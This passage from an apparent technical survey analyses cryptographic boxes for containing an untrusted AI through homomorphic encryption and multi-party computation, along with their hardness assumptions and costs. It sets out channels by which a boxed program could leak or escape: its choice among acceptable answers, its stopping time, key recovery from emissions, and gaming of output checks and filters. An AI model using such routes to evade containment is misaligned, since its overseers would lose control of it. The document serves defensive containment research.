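2. Until the owner decrypts something, the evaluator works only from ciphertexts and public information, for a number of steps that does not depend on the program.
3. Suppose that the untrusted program nevertheless has an effect on the world that someone could feasibly detect, and that the harmless program does not have it.
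4. Then anyone could distinguish the two ciphertexts by giving one of them to the evaluator and looking for the effect.
5. This contradicts the first premise, so the program has no such effect.

Suppose a particular thermometer reading occurs in 60% of runs with the untrusted program and 40% of runs with the harmless one. An observer who guesses "untrusted" when the reading occurs and "harmless" otherwise is right 60% of the time. In general, a difference of δ between the two probabilities gives a success rate of 1/2 + δ/2. Secure encryption makes any such advantage negligible, so δ must be negligible too. *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) gives a more extreme example: if the code made the evaluator's computer blow up, the explosion would reveal something about the code, which the encryption is supposed to prevent.

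The conclusion is weaker than noninterference, which requires the views with the untrusted program and with the harmless one to be identical. Here the views may differ, but nobody can feasibly tell which program produced which view.

In return, unlike a conventional proof of noninterference, the argument does not need a list of everything an outsider can observe about the evaluator. The evaluator's heat, power use and radio emissions all depend on the ciphertexts, the public instructions and the hardware. Even a recording of all of them for the whole run would be computed from a ciphertext by a feasible physical process. If the recording revealed which program was encrypted, that process would have broken the encryption.

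*Side-channels*, an essay on leaks into and out of computations, points out that physical events tend to radiate information in all directions, which is very hard to stop. Under homomorphic encryption the evaluator still radiates information, but nobody can use that information to learn about the program without the key.

This is also why the argument does not apply to an enclave. A homomorphic evaluator never has the decrypted program, but a processor with encrypted memory decrypts the program to run it, so the processor's timing and power use can depend on what the program does.

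A commenter suggested that the program might find a processor instruction that gives off radiation and use it to interfere with a wireless network. Another replied that the program couldn't control when that instruction ran or what it did without breaking the encryption. In the toy scheme, a program can set one of its own bits to 1, but it has no information about whether the processor is holding 714, 510 or some other number. The number depends on random choices made during encryption, which Christiano noted have to be kept secret along with the key.

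The first premise treats the machine room as an attacker's computer, so the hardness assumption has to hold against anything that could physically happen there, including quantum computation. Christiano noted that the argument could fail if the proof contains a mistake, the laws of physics differ from what physicists expect, or a quantum computer can solve the underlying problem. If none of these is the case, he argued, containment doesn't depend on how intelligent the program is. This property is unusual for a containment method and is the scheme's main attraction.

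### Keeping the secret key apart

The argument applies only to people and machines without the secret key. Encryption does not contain the program for anyone who has the key, because they can read the evaluator's memory and the program can write a message of any length there.

The owner's machine has to generate the key, store it and use it to decrypt, so its emissions can leak the key. Christiano acknowledged that a powerful enough AI might recover the key from sufficiently thorough sensor readings. He thought doing the work on a quantum computer could probably prevent this. For the "fantastically paranoid", he proposed destroying the key and leaving something that could decrypt only legitimate outputs. When a commenter asked how, he conceded that this was probably impossible on ordinary computers, though he had reason to think quantum ones could do it. A later comment, evidently also by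 Christiano, mentions credible proposals for a form of obfuscation that would suit the purpose better.

So the owner still faces Lampson's problem of finding every channel, but now for the machine that holds the key. This is easier than isolating an arbitrary and possibly brilliant program, because that machine runs only key generation and decryption, which are short, known procedures that experts can examine in advance. It never runs the untrusted program, and it does not need to store it either, because encryption uses only the public key and can take place on a different machine.

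A different kind of gap is that the owner knows which program is running. One commenter worried that a program might simulate people and mistreat them, and that an owner who expected this could feel pressure to release it even without receiving any message from it. Christiano replied that this danger existed before anyone built the box, and that running the program in it was no worse than having the code lying around. He may be right, but the proof does not establish this. It shows that the evaluator's behaviour reveals nothing to someone without the key, and does not cover how people might act on what they already know.

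### A running time fixed in advance

An encrypted program cannot use its stopping time to send a signal. If it finishes early, the evaluator continues through the remaining steps, and nobody without the key can tell that they are idle. Gentry explains that the evaluator must process every ciphertext unless somebody has revealed which data matter. Skipping the second half, for example, would reveal that it did not affect the result. The output size must also be fixed beforehand, so the evaluator truncates longer results and pads shorter ones with zeros.

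The program's length and running time remain visible. *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* recommends padding the program and setting very generous upper limits on both. The program keeps its answer in a reserved part of its memory until the time limit is reached.

These precautions require a lot of extra computation, and any shortcut can open a channel. An owner might decrypt a "finished?" bit every hour to avoid running idle steps. If the program may finish in any of 24 hours, its choice of hour can reveal log2(24), or about 4.6, bits. Gentry mentions that a customer who reveals which 1% of their files matters can cut the evaluator's work by a factor of 100. This is safe for containment if the owner chooses the files before the run. If the untrusted program chooses one of 100 equal blocks, each request can reveal log2(100), or about 6.6, bits to the evaluator.

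### What the decrypted answer can carry

The proof covers the computation only until its output is decrypted. A decrypted answer of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and the program may be able to choose among all those that pass the check. If a problem has just one correct answer, such as the prime factors of a number, the program can only supply it or fail to. That still gives the program control over one bit, and a commenter remarked that even one bit is too much control if people need it to be a 1.

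Problems with several acceptable answers give the program more choice, as Christiano noted. Suppose the owner asks for a delivery route under 500 kilometres and a million routes qualify. The program can return any of them or none, so its choice can carry log2(1,000,001), or about 20, bits. The owner can reduce this by asking for the shortest route and specifying how to break ties, but the check must then establish that no shorter route exists, which is much harder than measuring a route's length.

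The owner also must not decrypt rejected answers. A commenter noted that someone with the key might do so out of curiosity, and Christiano agreed that this was a problem. The device that allows decryption only if an answer is legitimate was partly meant to prevent this. Similarly, a dishonest evaluator can skip the check and send the program's raw answer to be decrypted. The usual definition of indistinguishability does not cover an attacker who can get ciphertexts of their choice decrypted. An owner who doesn't control the evaluator therefore needs separate evidence that it ran the check.

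*FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) accepts the principle behind the box and objects mainly to its computational overhead. It also warns that whoever holds the keys and runs the evaluation would decide whether a superintelligent system is released, and considers this concentration of power dangerous in itself. It suggests splitting the key so that several holders must agree before anything can be decrypted, which would also make an impulsive decryption less likely.

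### The automatic check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long written about friendly AI, doubted that Christiano's original plan would ever be useful. In a comment, he said it was very unlikely that people would be able to build a hostile superintelligence and prove that an AI it had built was friendly, yet be unable to build a friendly AI directly. The proofs he had in mind start with a fairly simple system, built by people with good intentions, and show that those intentions survive as the system modifies itself. Certifying a finished system from a hostile source would need considerably stronger methods.

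Christiano thought this underestimated how much a superintelligence could help by writing the proof itself. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and a computer can do it mechanically. On this view, the owner needs a formal language that can define "friendly" and a program that checks proofs in it. He admitted that developing such a language might be as hard as the original problem. When another commenter called the project too difficult to get right, Christiano answered that the weak point was the friendliness test, not the quarantine.

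Yudkowsky and Christiano were to some extent arguing about different things. Yudkowsky objected to the use Christiano first proposed for the box. His objection doesn't affect the argument for containment, but it matters a good deal for what anyone could do with the box. The check can safely reject good answers, but it must not accept bad ones, because the program may be searching for exactly those. A check that wrongly accepts one bad answer in a billion would be excellent against random mistakes, but a program that knows the check and can try a trillion bad answers should find about 1,000 that pass.

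Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove that some checks of this sort are impossible. A filter on a language model's output is a program that reads the prompt and the answer and decides whether to let the answer through. They show that for any model and any prompt, there is a second model, about as fast, and a measure of harm by which all the second model's answers to harmful prompts are harmful. Yet no efficient filter, even one that runs for longer than the model, can distinguish those answers from the first model's answers to the original prompt. The proof assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, which nobody can solve without a set amount of computation.

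This worst-case result shows that such a model and such a measure of harm exist, not that any model in use is like this. The measure is meant to represent harm that emerges only over time, and it may take far longer to compute than the filter is allowed to run. Ball and colleagues note that a filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, so their theorem doesn't rule out a check that multiplies two prime factors and compares the result with the original number. It also doesn't rule out a check that rejects every answer without a valid proof, though that check would reject many harmless answers too. The difficulty is with answers such as long business plans or large pieces of software, which people want to accept on their apparent merits and whose consequences are hard to foresee. In small experiments, Ball and colleagues also found that many harmful answers got past two filters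 then in use.

Christiano's more modest suggestion is easier to defend. He proposed checks simple enough to verify completely. One such check would test whether a short program correctly predicts a set of physical measurements, and would report only yes or no. In a later comment that appears to be his, he stands by the cryptography but no longer endorses the proposal or finds it interesting.

### The owner and the third party

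The claim is that, until the owner decrypts something, the program has no effect that anyone without the key could feasibly distinguish from the effect of a harmless program. An owner who generated the key and encrypted the program personally has a theorem to this effect. It is conditional on the hardness assumption, on the secrecy of the key and the random choices, and on the software that performed the encryption having done so correctly. The owner knows at first hand that some of these conditions hold. (*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* proposes splitting the computation among several computers, which would remove the hardness assumption.)

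Watching the evaluator adds almost nothing to the owner's confidence. If someone has copied the key or secretly found a way to break the encryption, the ciphertexts look the same and the evaluator behaves the same way. The owner deduces that the computation is isolated from the assumptions that the key is secret and the encryption is unbroken, and would probably not notice if either were false.

A foreign inspector who arrives later is in a much weaker position. The ciphertexts do not reveal which program they contain, and the inspector did not see who handled the key. The inspector could insist on generating the key, but would then be able to read the owner's program. Even then, the owner could have run a second, unencrypted copy of the program on another machine connected to the internet. The ciphertexts, the evaluator's records and the decrypted answer would be the same whether or not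 that copy ran, so their strength as evidence against it is 1. The inspector has to trust the owner that no such copy ran and, unless the inspector made and guarded the key, that the key was kept away from the evaluator.

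## Hardness assumptions and the cost of encrypted computation

A cryptographic box contains a program only as long as nobody can feasibly break the encryption. Most homomorphic schemes in use rely on the difficulty of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving a set of linear equations that each contain a small error.

### Learning with errors

Suppose the secret is the pair (5, 11) and all arithmetic is modulo 97, so every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 97. The owner of the secret picks two random coefficients, multiplies the first by 5 and the second by 11, and adds the two products and a small random error between −2 and 2. The coefficients and the final result are public.

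| Coefficients | Exact result | Error | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 60 | 51 | +1 | 52 |
| 33, 8 | 59 | −2 | 57 |
| 10, 90 | 70 | +2 | 72 |

If the owner published the exact results, anyone could find the secret by solving the first two rows as simultaneous equations. The same method applied to the published results gives (93, 60), which fits the first two rows exactly but gives 25 instead of 72 in the third. Solving the equations multiplies the errors by large numbers, so the errors can end up anywhere from 0 to 96.

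With two unknowns, an attacker can try all 9,409 possible pairs. With 500 unknowns there are more than 10^990 possibilities, and nobody has published a feasible way to solve the problem when the error sizes are well chosen. The general problem has *m* equations in *n* unknowns modulo *q*, with errors drawn from a fixed distribution (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025, *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem*).

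To encrypt a bit, the owner adds 48, about half of 97, to the published result if the bit is 1. The first row then gives 52 + 48 = 100, or 3 modulo 97. Anyone who knows the secret can subtract the exact result, 51, which leaves 49. This is close to 48, so the bit is 1. If the bit were 0, the subtraction would leave 1, which is close to 0. Adding two of these ciphertexts adds both their bits and their errors, so the errors behave like the noise in the whole-number scheme of the previous section.

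### Why structure buys speed

Each equation in the table needs its own coefficients, so *n* equations in *n* unknowns take *n*² random numbers. Ring-LWE, the structured form of the problem, gets *n* equations out of only *n* numbers by treating the lists as polynomials. In the small example, the secret becomes 5 + 11x and the first row of coefficients becomes 14 + 60x. Multiplying them under the rule that x² = −1 gives

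(14 + 60x)(5 + 11x) = 70 + 454x + 660x² = −590 + 454x = 89 + 66x (modulo 97).

With errors of 1 and −2, the published polynomial is 90 + 64x. It contains two noisy equations, one with coefficients 14 and −60 and the other with 60 and 14, so the second reuses the numbers of the first. Larger versions use the rule xⁿ = −1, where *n* is a power of two. Polynomials under this rule form a power-of-two cyclotomic ring of degree *n*.

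At *n* = 65,536, a size that homomorphic encryption needs, structured equations take 65,536 random numbers instead of about 4.3 billion. A method related to the Fourier transform multiplies two polynomials of this size in roughly *n* log₂ *n* steps, or about a million instead of 4.3 billion. One ciphertext can also hold *n*/2 separate numbers, and a single operation adds or multiplies all of them.

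In return, the owner has to assume that the repeated pattern gives an attacker no useful help. Module-LWE is a compromise that uses a small grid of polynomials, and its "rank" is roughly the number along one side. NIST, the US standards body, chose Module-LWE for its key-exchange standard, ML-KEM, and its digital signature standard, ML-DSA. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recalls asking in 2022 why people didn't accept larger keys in exchange for a less structured problem, and never getting an answer that fully made sense.

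### The lattice papers of November 2026

According to *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026), Anthropic's researchers used unreleased Claude models to produce four theoretical papers on lattice cryptography, which the company released on 30 November 2026. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. Three independent researchers confirmed the attack to the US broadcaster NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

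The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) had received the results two weeks earlier. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as *n* raised to the power poly(*k*) log(*n*), where *n* is the degree, *k* is the rank and poly(*k*) is a polynomial in *k*. For a fixed rank, this running time is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any fixed power of *n* but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ.

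When the polynomials' degree *n* doubles from 256 to 512, an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps goes from 2^256 to 2^512 steps, while one that takes *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps goes from 2^64 to 2^81. If attacks of the second kind are possible, increasing the degree adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

Those small exponents leave out the constants, which are enormous. CIRG calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, making it vastly slower than the best known methods. It also needs a large quantum computer. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. Other results in the papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards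 this as meaningful evidence for their security against quantum computers.

Cryptographers differ on how worried to be about the structured problems. Aaronson first said that they could no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and that constants "very often are improved". *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his later update, which adds that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the practical effect might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce that. CIRG expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will make real systems easier to break. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises users of the current standards to do nothing for now, since a hasty change could introduce mistakes.

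### Homomorphic encryption's larger parameters

Most of this advice concerns ML-KEM and ML-DSA, whose parameters are small. A homomorphic scheme needs a much larger modulus to leave room for noise to grow during multiplication. A larger modulus makes the underlying problem easier if the errors stay the same size, so designers compensate by raising the dimension. Mark Schultz-Wu said on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that, in general, the fancier the lattice scheme, the larger both numbers have to be. Ryan lists degrees of 256, 512 and 1,024 for the standardised schemes. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for running language models on encrypted data, uses degree 65,536 and a 1,763-bit modulus.

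That difference could matter because the new algorithm's advantage appears as the degree grows. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising the rank, which CIRG points out does not increase the attack's advantage. Homomorphic schemes based on Ring-LWE raise the degree instead.

The attack may still be impractical at degree 65,536, and may be no faster there than older attacks. Suppose it took *n* to the power *c* log₂ *n* steps at degree *n*, for some constant *c*. At degree 65,536 that would be 2^(256*c*) steps, which is below the usual security target of 2^128 only if *c* is less than one half. This calculation ignores the modulus, the error size and the rank. Ryan notes that all three have an outsized effect on whether an attack succeeds.

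As of 5 December 2026, no cryptographer appears to have published an estimate of the resources the attack would need against the parameters used in homomorphic encryption. CIRG's assessment does not mention homomorphic encryption. In January, Zama (2026), a company that sells homomorphic encryption software, described its sample parameters as meeting NIST's first level of post-quantum security, but the new algorithm did not exist yet. An owner who wants to avoid this uncertainty can use a scheme based on unstructured LWE, but would lose most of the efficiency that makes structured schemes usable.

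Yilei Chen caused a similar alarm in April 2024 by posting a paper proposing a fast quantum algorithm for LWE with certain parameters. Smart pointed out in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* that homomorphic encryption depends on the same problem. Aaronson wrote in *That IACR preprint* that a full quantum break of LWE, which Chen did not claim, would bring down homomorphic encryption along with much else. Other researchers found an error in Chen's paper within about a week. The 2026 algorithm has held up so far, but it applies only to structured problems.

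### Guarantees that can lapse

A few days after the lattice papers, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, dated 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name any algorithm or describe any methods. It says the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies still brought forward the replacement of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

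Nobody outside a small group can judge these findings yet. That the companies changed their schedule is some evidence that they take the findings seriously, since replacing cryptography early is expensive. The statement does not cover homomorphic encryption, but it may matter to other methods of checking isolation, because the signatures on machines' reports about their own software also rely on public-key cryptography.

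Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. A Claude model, with occasional guidance from one researcher, found the attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38. HAWK relies on a different lattice problem from LWE, and the attack does not apply to other lattice schemes. An earlier attack had completely broken SIKE, another candidate in NIST's process, in an hour on a laptop.

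Cryptographers assume a problem is hard largely because many capable people have failed to solve it. This is reasonable evidence, and the best available for most public-key encryption. It is weaker evidence that AI models will also fail, which is a problem for an encrypted box originally meant to contain a program smarter than its owner.

If such an assumption proves false, it was already false when earlier systems relied on it. The joint statement says its unnamed weaknesses "have always existed". If somebody finds a fast attack on Ring-LWE in 2030, then every box built on it in 2026 relied on a false assumption, though it may still have contained its program because nobody knew the attack at the time. Anyone who recorded the ciphertexts could also decrypt them in 2030 and read whatever the program had written in its memory, including messages addressed to them. In Christiano's plan for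 the box, the evaluator destroys the encrypted program after the run. This removes the later risk only if no copy survives, which the owner cannot verify from the ciphertexts.

### The measured cost of running a model

Homomorphic encryption is now barely fast enough for researchers to run real language models under it. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor. One pass over a 128-token input took 366.4 seconds, compared with 1,651.9 seconds for an earlier method adapted to the same model and hardware.

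One pass through the model gives its scores for the next token. To write a sentence, the machine must pick a token from those scores, append it to the input and run the model again. In most systems, the customer decrypts the scores, picks a token and sends it back encrypted. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, built a system that runs the whole loop on the server without decrypting anything until the end. They ran it on GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters.

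| Source | Model | Work on one H100 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | 32-token prompt and first new token | 4,630 s |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | Each later token | 544 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One pass over 128 tokens | 366.4 s |
| Kanpak and Unat | Llama-3-8B | Each later token (projected) | At least 1,569 s |

At these speeds, GPT-2 small takes almost six hours to write 30 tokens. The projected time for Llama-3-8B includes only bootstrapping, the step that removes noise from a ciphertext. It is still four times as long as the time Fan and colleagues measured for a pass over a whole input, so speed depends heavily on how a system arranges numbers inside its ciphertexts.

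Keeping the loop on the server is convenient for a customer who wants privacy, but it matters more for containment. If the owner decrypts and re-encrypts every token, the machine that holds the key handles the program's output hundreds of times, and the program sends the owner a new message each time. Kanpak and Unat found that letting the customer pick the tokens would reduce the server's time by only 2.2%.

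Both systems encrypt the customer's prompt but leave the model's weights readable on the server, so neither is a cryptographic box. The processor's heat and power use can depend on the weights. Christiano's argument for containing an untrusted model requires the owner to encrypt the weights too.

Encrypting the model's weights as well would take far more memory. With *Cachemir*'s parameters, a full-size ciphertext consists of two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients of 1,763 bits each, or about 29 megabytes. It holds 32,768 numbers, so each number takes about 880 bytes, against 2 bytes for an ordinary model weight. Llama-3-8B would grow from 16 gigabytes to about 7 terabytes, although ciphertexts with less room left for multiplication are smaller. The server would also have to multiply ciphertexts by other ciphertexts, which is slower than multiplying them by known weights, as it does now.

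### Testing the forum estimate

The forum post objecting to the box's computational overhead estimates a slowdown of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times. The new measurements fall within that range. An unencrypted GPT-2 small takes perhaps 5 milliseconds per token on a modern graphics processor, so 544 seconds is a slowdown of about 110,000 times. If an unencrypted pass of Llama-3-8B over 128 tokens takes 10 milliseconds, Fan and colleagues' slowdown is about 37,000 times. Both unencrypted times are rough guesses, but either result would leave the range only if its guess were wrong by a factor of nearly ten or more. Encrypting the weights would increase both slowdowns.

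The post also reports that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit integers takes 9 seconds, but this is a poor guide to how long an encrypted language model would take to run. In Kanpak and Unat's system, a bootstrap takes 368.4 milliseconds and a multiplication is about a thousand times faster, so one multiplication takes around 0.4 milliseconds. It also handles up to 16,384 numbers at once. The arithmetic is approximate, which is usually good enough for neural networks but not for calculations that must be exact, such as bank balances.

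More of the post's argument depends on a formula in which the cost grows as λ⁴ × 2^L. λ is the security parameter, and L is the circuit depth, the number of operations that must happen one after another. If the formula were right, every extra step of depth would double the cost, and a deep computation would be infeasible on any hardware.

Without bootstrapping, each level of multiplication in the previous section's whole-number scheme doubles the length of the noise, so 100 bits of noise become about 105 million bits after 20 levels. With bootstrapping, the amount of computation grows far more slowly. In Kanpak and Unat's system, a fresh ciphertext allows 13 successive multiplications before it needs another bootstrap, so a computation twice as deep needs about twice as many bootstraps.

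The post describes its formula as already including bootstrapping, but the measurements contradict that. Kanpak and Unat's unoptimised system needed 3,814 bootstraps per token for nanoGPT, which has 6 layers, and about 3 times as many (11,751) for GPT-2 small, which has 12. Each layer adds many levels of depth, but even if it added only one, the formula would predict a factor of at least 2^6, or 64. For Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, they calculate 93,085 bootstraps, about 8 times as many as for GPT-2 small, whereas the formula would predict a factor of more than a million.

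They also derived an equation for the number of bootstraps from the structure of the model. For GPT-2 small, in the setting they measured, it is

bootstraps = 96 × 3 × *n* + 731 × 3 + 54,

where *n* is the number of tokens so far and 3 is the number of ciphertexts that hold them. At *n* = 33 this gives 11,751, exactly as measured. The count rises in a straight line with the length of the text, and storing earlier results in encrypted form removes most of even that growth. So the post is roughly right about today's slowdown, but wrong about how the cost scales.

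This makes faster hardware more useful than the formula implies, because engineers can reduce a constant slowdown. Breakthroughs in algorithms and chips might reduce the overhead to between 10 and 100 times, according to the post itself. Getting from a 110,000-fold slowdown to a 100-fold one would take a further 1,100-fold improvement. Kanpak and Unat's software changes alone cut the time per token for GPT-2 small by a factor of almost 9.

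A dedicated chip would have to speed up more than bootstrapping. The 1,072 bootstraps in an optimised GPT-2 token take about 395 of the 544 seconds, so a chip that made them instantaneous would still leave about 149 seconds of other work. Adding ordinary processors gives a limited speedup because many bootstraps have to wait for earlier ones to finish. On nanoGPT, using two to four H100s instead of one cut the time per token by 9 to 13%. *TurboFHE* (2026) presents software that automatically decides how to divide encrypted inference among several processors, which may improve on this for larger models.

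### Training under encryption

The forum post considers encrypting the whole development of an AI system, including its training, which is much harder than running a finished model under encryption. Training processes a huge number of tokens, and each one takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it, because training also requires computing how to adjust the weights.

Meta trained Llama-3-8B on about 15 trillion tokens. At Fan and colleagues' speed, one pass takes about 2.9 seconds per token, so training would take about 8.6 seconds per token, or 4 million years on one H100. 100,000 H100s working perfectly in parallel would take about 40 years. This estimate is optimistic because Fan and colleagues measured their speed with unencrypted weights. In encrypted training, the weights would depend on encrypted data and so be encrypted too, and the machine would have to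 keep bootstrapping them as each update built on the last.

An owner can avoid this overhead by training the model unencrypted and encrypting it afterwards, but the box then protects only later runs. During training, the model processes trillions of tokens on machines whose heat, timing and network traffic could all depend on what it is doing, so the owner needs another way to contain it for that period.

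## Splitting a computation among parties who must not collude

An owner who does not want to depend on a hardness assumption can split a program among several machines so that each handles only random numbers. This method, secure multi-party computation, lets several parties compute a result together without showing one another their inputs. *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) and *Multiparty Unconditionally Secure Protocols* (Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård, 1988) independently proved that this works for any function. The secrecy is information-theoretic, meaning that it holds against unlimited computing power, but the owner has to assume that not too many of the parties pool what they know.

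### Secret sharing

Both proofs build on secret sharing, which Shamir and Blakley had invented separately. Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 11 and the secret is 5. The owner picks a slope at random, say 3, and gives three machines the values of the line 5 + 3x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 0 and 3. Any two machines can recover the secret because two points determine a line, but one machine alone cannot. From the share 8, a machine can compute only that the secret and the slope add up to 8, and each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope. Since the owner chose the slope at random, the share does not make any secret more likely than it was before.

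To add two secrets, each machine adds its own two shares and sends no messages.

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Line | Value at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First secret | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 + 3x | 5 |
| Second secret | 0 | 7 | 3 | 4 + 7x | 4 |
| Sum | 8 | 7 | 6 | 9 + 10x | 9 |

Multiplication is harder. If each machine multiplies its two shares, the results are 0, 0 and 9, which lie on the parabola 9 + 3x + 10x². Its value at x = 0 is correct, since 5 × 4 = 20, which is 9 modulo 11. (The sum, 5 + 4, is also 9 by coincidence.) But it takes three points to determine a parabola, and multiplying by another line would give a curve that takes four, one more than the three machines have. A second problem, noted by Ben-Or and colleagues, is that the product of two random lines is not a completely random parabola.

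The machines therefore need an extra round of messages to get back to a line. In a slightly simplified version of the method that Chaum and colleagues use, it works like this:

1. The machines jointly create a random number that none of them knows, say 6, by adding up random numbers that each contributes. They share it twice, once on a parabola and once on a line such as 6 + 2x, whose points are 8, 10 and 1.
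2. Each machine adds its point on the random parabola to its share of the product and announces the total. Together the totals reveal 9 + 6 = 15, or 4. This gives nothing away about the product, because the random number could equally well have been anything.
3. Each machine subtracts its point on the random line from 4. The results are 7, 5 and 3, which lie on the line 9 + 9x, so the machines again share the product on a line.

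The machines can create the random numbers before the run starts, and multiplications that don't depend on each other can share a round. The number of rounds then depends on the length of the longest chain of multiplications that must happen one after another.

### How many parties can misbehave

Ben-Or and colleagues show that when all *n* parties follow the protocol, any group smaller than *n*/2 that pools what it receives learns nothing beyond its own inputs and results. If the colluding parties may also send false messages, there must be fewer than *n*/3 of them.

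| Parties | Largest group that can safely pool information | Largest group that can safely send false messages too |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 |

With only three machines, the sum in the example cannot be recovered if one machine reports a false share. Suppose machine 3 reports 5 instead of 6. The points 8, 7 and 5 do not lie on one line, so something is wrong, but each pair of points gives a different answer (9, 0 or 4) and nobody can tell which pair is correct. A fourth machine, whose correct share is 5, makes it possible to identify the false share, because the points from machines 1, 2 and 4 lie on one line and the point from machine 3 does not.

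Two parties are too few even if both are honest. Ben-Or and colleagues note that two people with one bit each cannot find out whether at least one bit is a 1 without leaking more than the answer. They proved that neither limit can be raised in their setting, where each pair of parties has a private line.

Chaum and colleagues point out that the secrecy of the whole protocol is only as strong as the secrecy of the private channels between the machines. If the machines protect their messages with ordinary public-key encryption, the owner is again relying on a hardness assumption. Chaum and colleagues give the example of writing messages on paper and handing them over, which would be impractical for a language model.

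### Terrisse's box

In July 2026, Terrisse proposed using multi-party computation to contain a dangerous AI program. The owner splits the program into shares and sends them to three machines. The machines run a public interpreter on the shares and return shares of the answer, which only the owner combines. Each machine receives random numbers whose distribution is the same for every program, so nothing that one machine does can depend on which program is running. This is Christiano's argument for homomorphic encryption with a stronger premise, because the distributions are identical rather than merely hard to tell apart.

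Terrisse demonstrated the protocol on the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. A large enough grid can simulate any computer, so the starting pattern can serve as the untrusted program. One step of a large pattern called Breeder 1 took about a second, and the same program without the protocol ran three times as fast. Terrisse also ran two simpler systems on a row of 256 cells. The one that needs only addition ran at about 133,000 steps a second, and the one that also needs multiplication ran at about 4,000.

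In theory, larger programs should not suffer a worse slowdown, because with a fixed number of parties the protocol replaces each operation with a fixed number of operations. Damgård and Nielsen's *Scalable and Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation* gives a protocol in which the traffic between honest-but-curious parties grows in proportion to the number of operations times the number of parties.

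Terrisse got the factor of three with all three sets of shares on one computer, so no message had to cross a network. The software also assumed that everyone followed the protocol. None of the demonstrations involved a neural network.

*From Models to Services* (2026) reports that PUMA, a system that uses three parties and assumes they follow the protocol, takes about 5 minutes per token to run a 7-billion-parameter language model. An unprotected model of that size might take 10 to 20 milliseconds, so PUMA is very roughly 15,000 to 30,000 times slower. Kanpak and Unat projected at least 1,569 seconds per token for a slightly larger model under homomorphic encryption. PUMA is about five times as fast as that, on different hardware, whereas Terrisse describes multi-party computation as several orders of magnitude faster than homomorphic encryption. The real gap may be wider than five times,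 because the homomorphic system leaves the model's weights readable. Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Inference*, describe a multi-party system that splits the weights among the machines too, as a box for an untrusted model would have to.

Much of the overhead is traffic between the parties. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites about 285 gigabytes for Iron and 60 gigabytes for BOLT, both earlier two-party systems.

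Distance adds delay as well. Terrisse recommends keeping the machines at least a kilometre apart, so that none of them picks up another's emissions. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a billion successive rounds would take at least 55 minutes. Between machines on opposite sides of the Earth, the same rounds would take about 16 months, even if the signals could travel straight through the planet.

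### Threefold or a hundredfold

The forum post that objected to the overhead of cryptographic boxes estimates that multi-party computation adds an overhead of 100 times or more. This differs from Terrisse's figure mostly because the two describe different systems. The post's design keeps homomorphic encryption and has several parties carry it out jointly, so that no single party controls the result. The hundredfold overhead therefore multiplies the overhead of encryption. With the earlier estimate of a 110,000-fold slowdown for GPT-2 small, the total slowdown would be about 11 million-fold. Terrisse drops the encryption and compares the protocol with an ordinary unprotected program.

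According to the post, the work in protocols based on secret sharing also grows with the square or cube of the number of parties. Ignoring constants, that is a factor of 9 to 27 for three parties and 100 to 1,000 for ten. An owner who wants containment without a hardness assumption has no reason to use both methods, but neither author's figure is a good estimate for a language model.

### The quantum scheme that failed

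Terrisse first hoped to use a single machine, and in *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* chose the quantum scheme from Liang's *Symmetric quantum fully homomorphic encryption with perfect security* (2013). The scheme hides quantum bits with a random key, needs no hardness assumption, and at most triples the number of operations. But Liang noted that the evaluator's operations depend on the secret key, so only someone who has the key can process the data. That alone makes the scheme unsuitable for a box, because the evaluator could use the key to decrypt the program.

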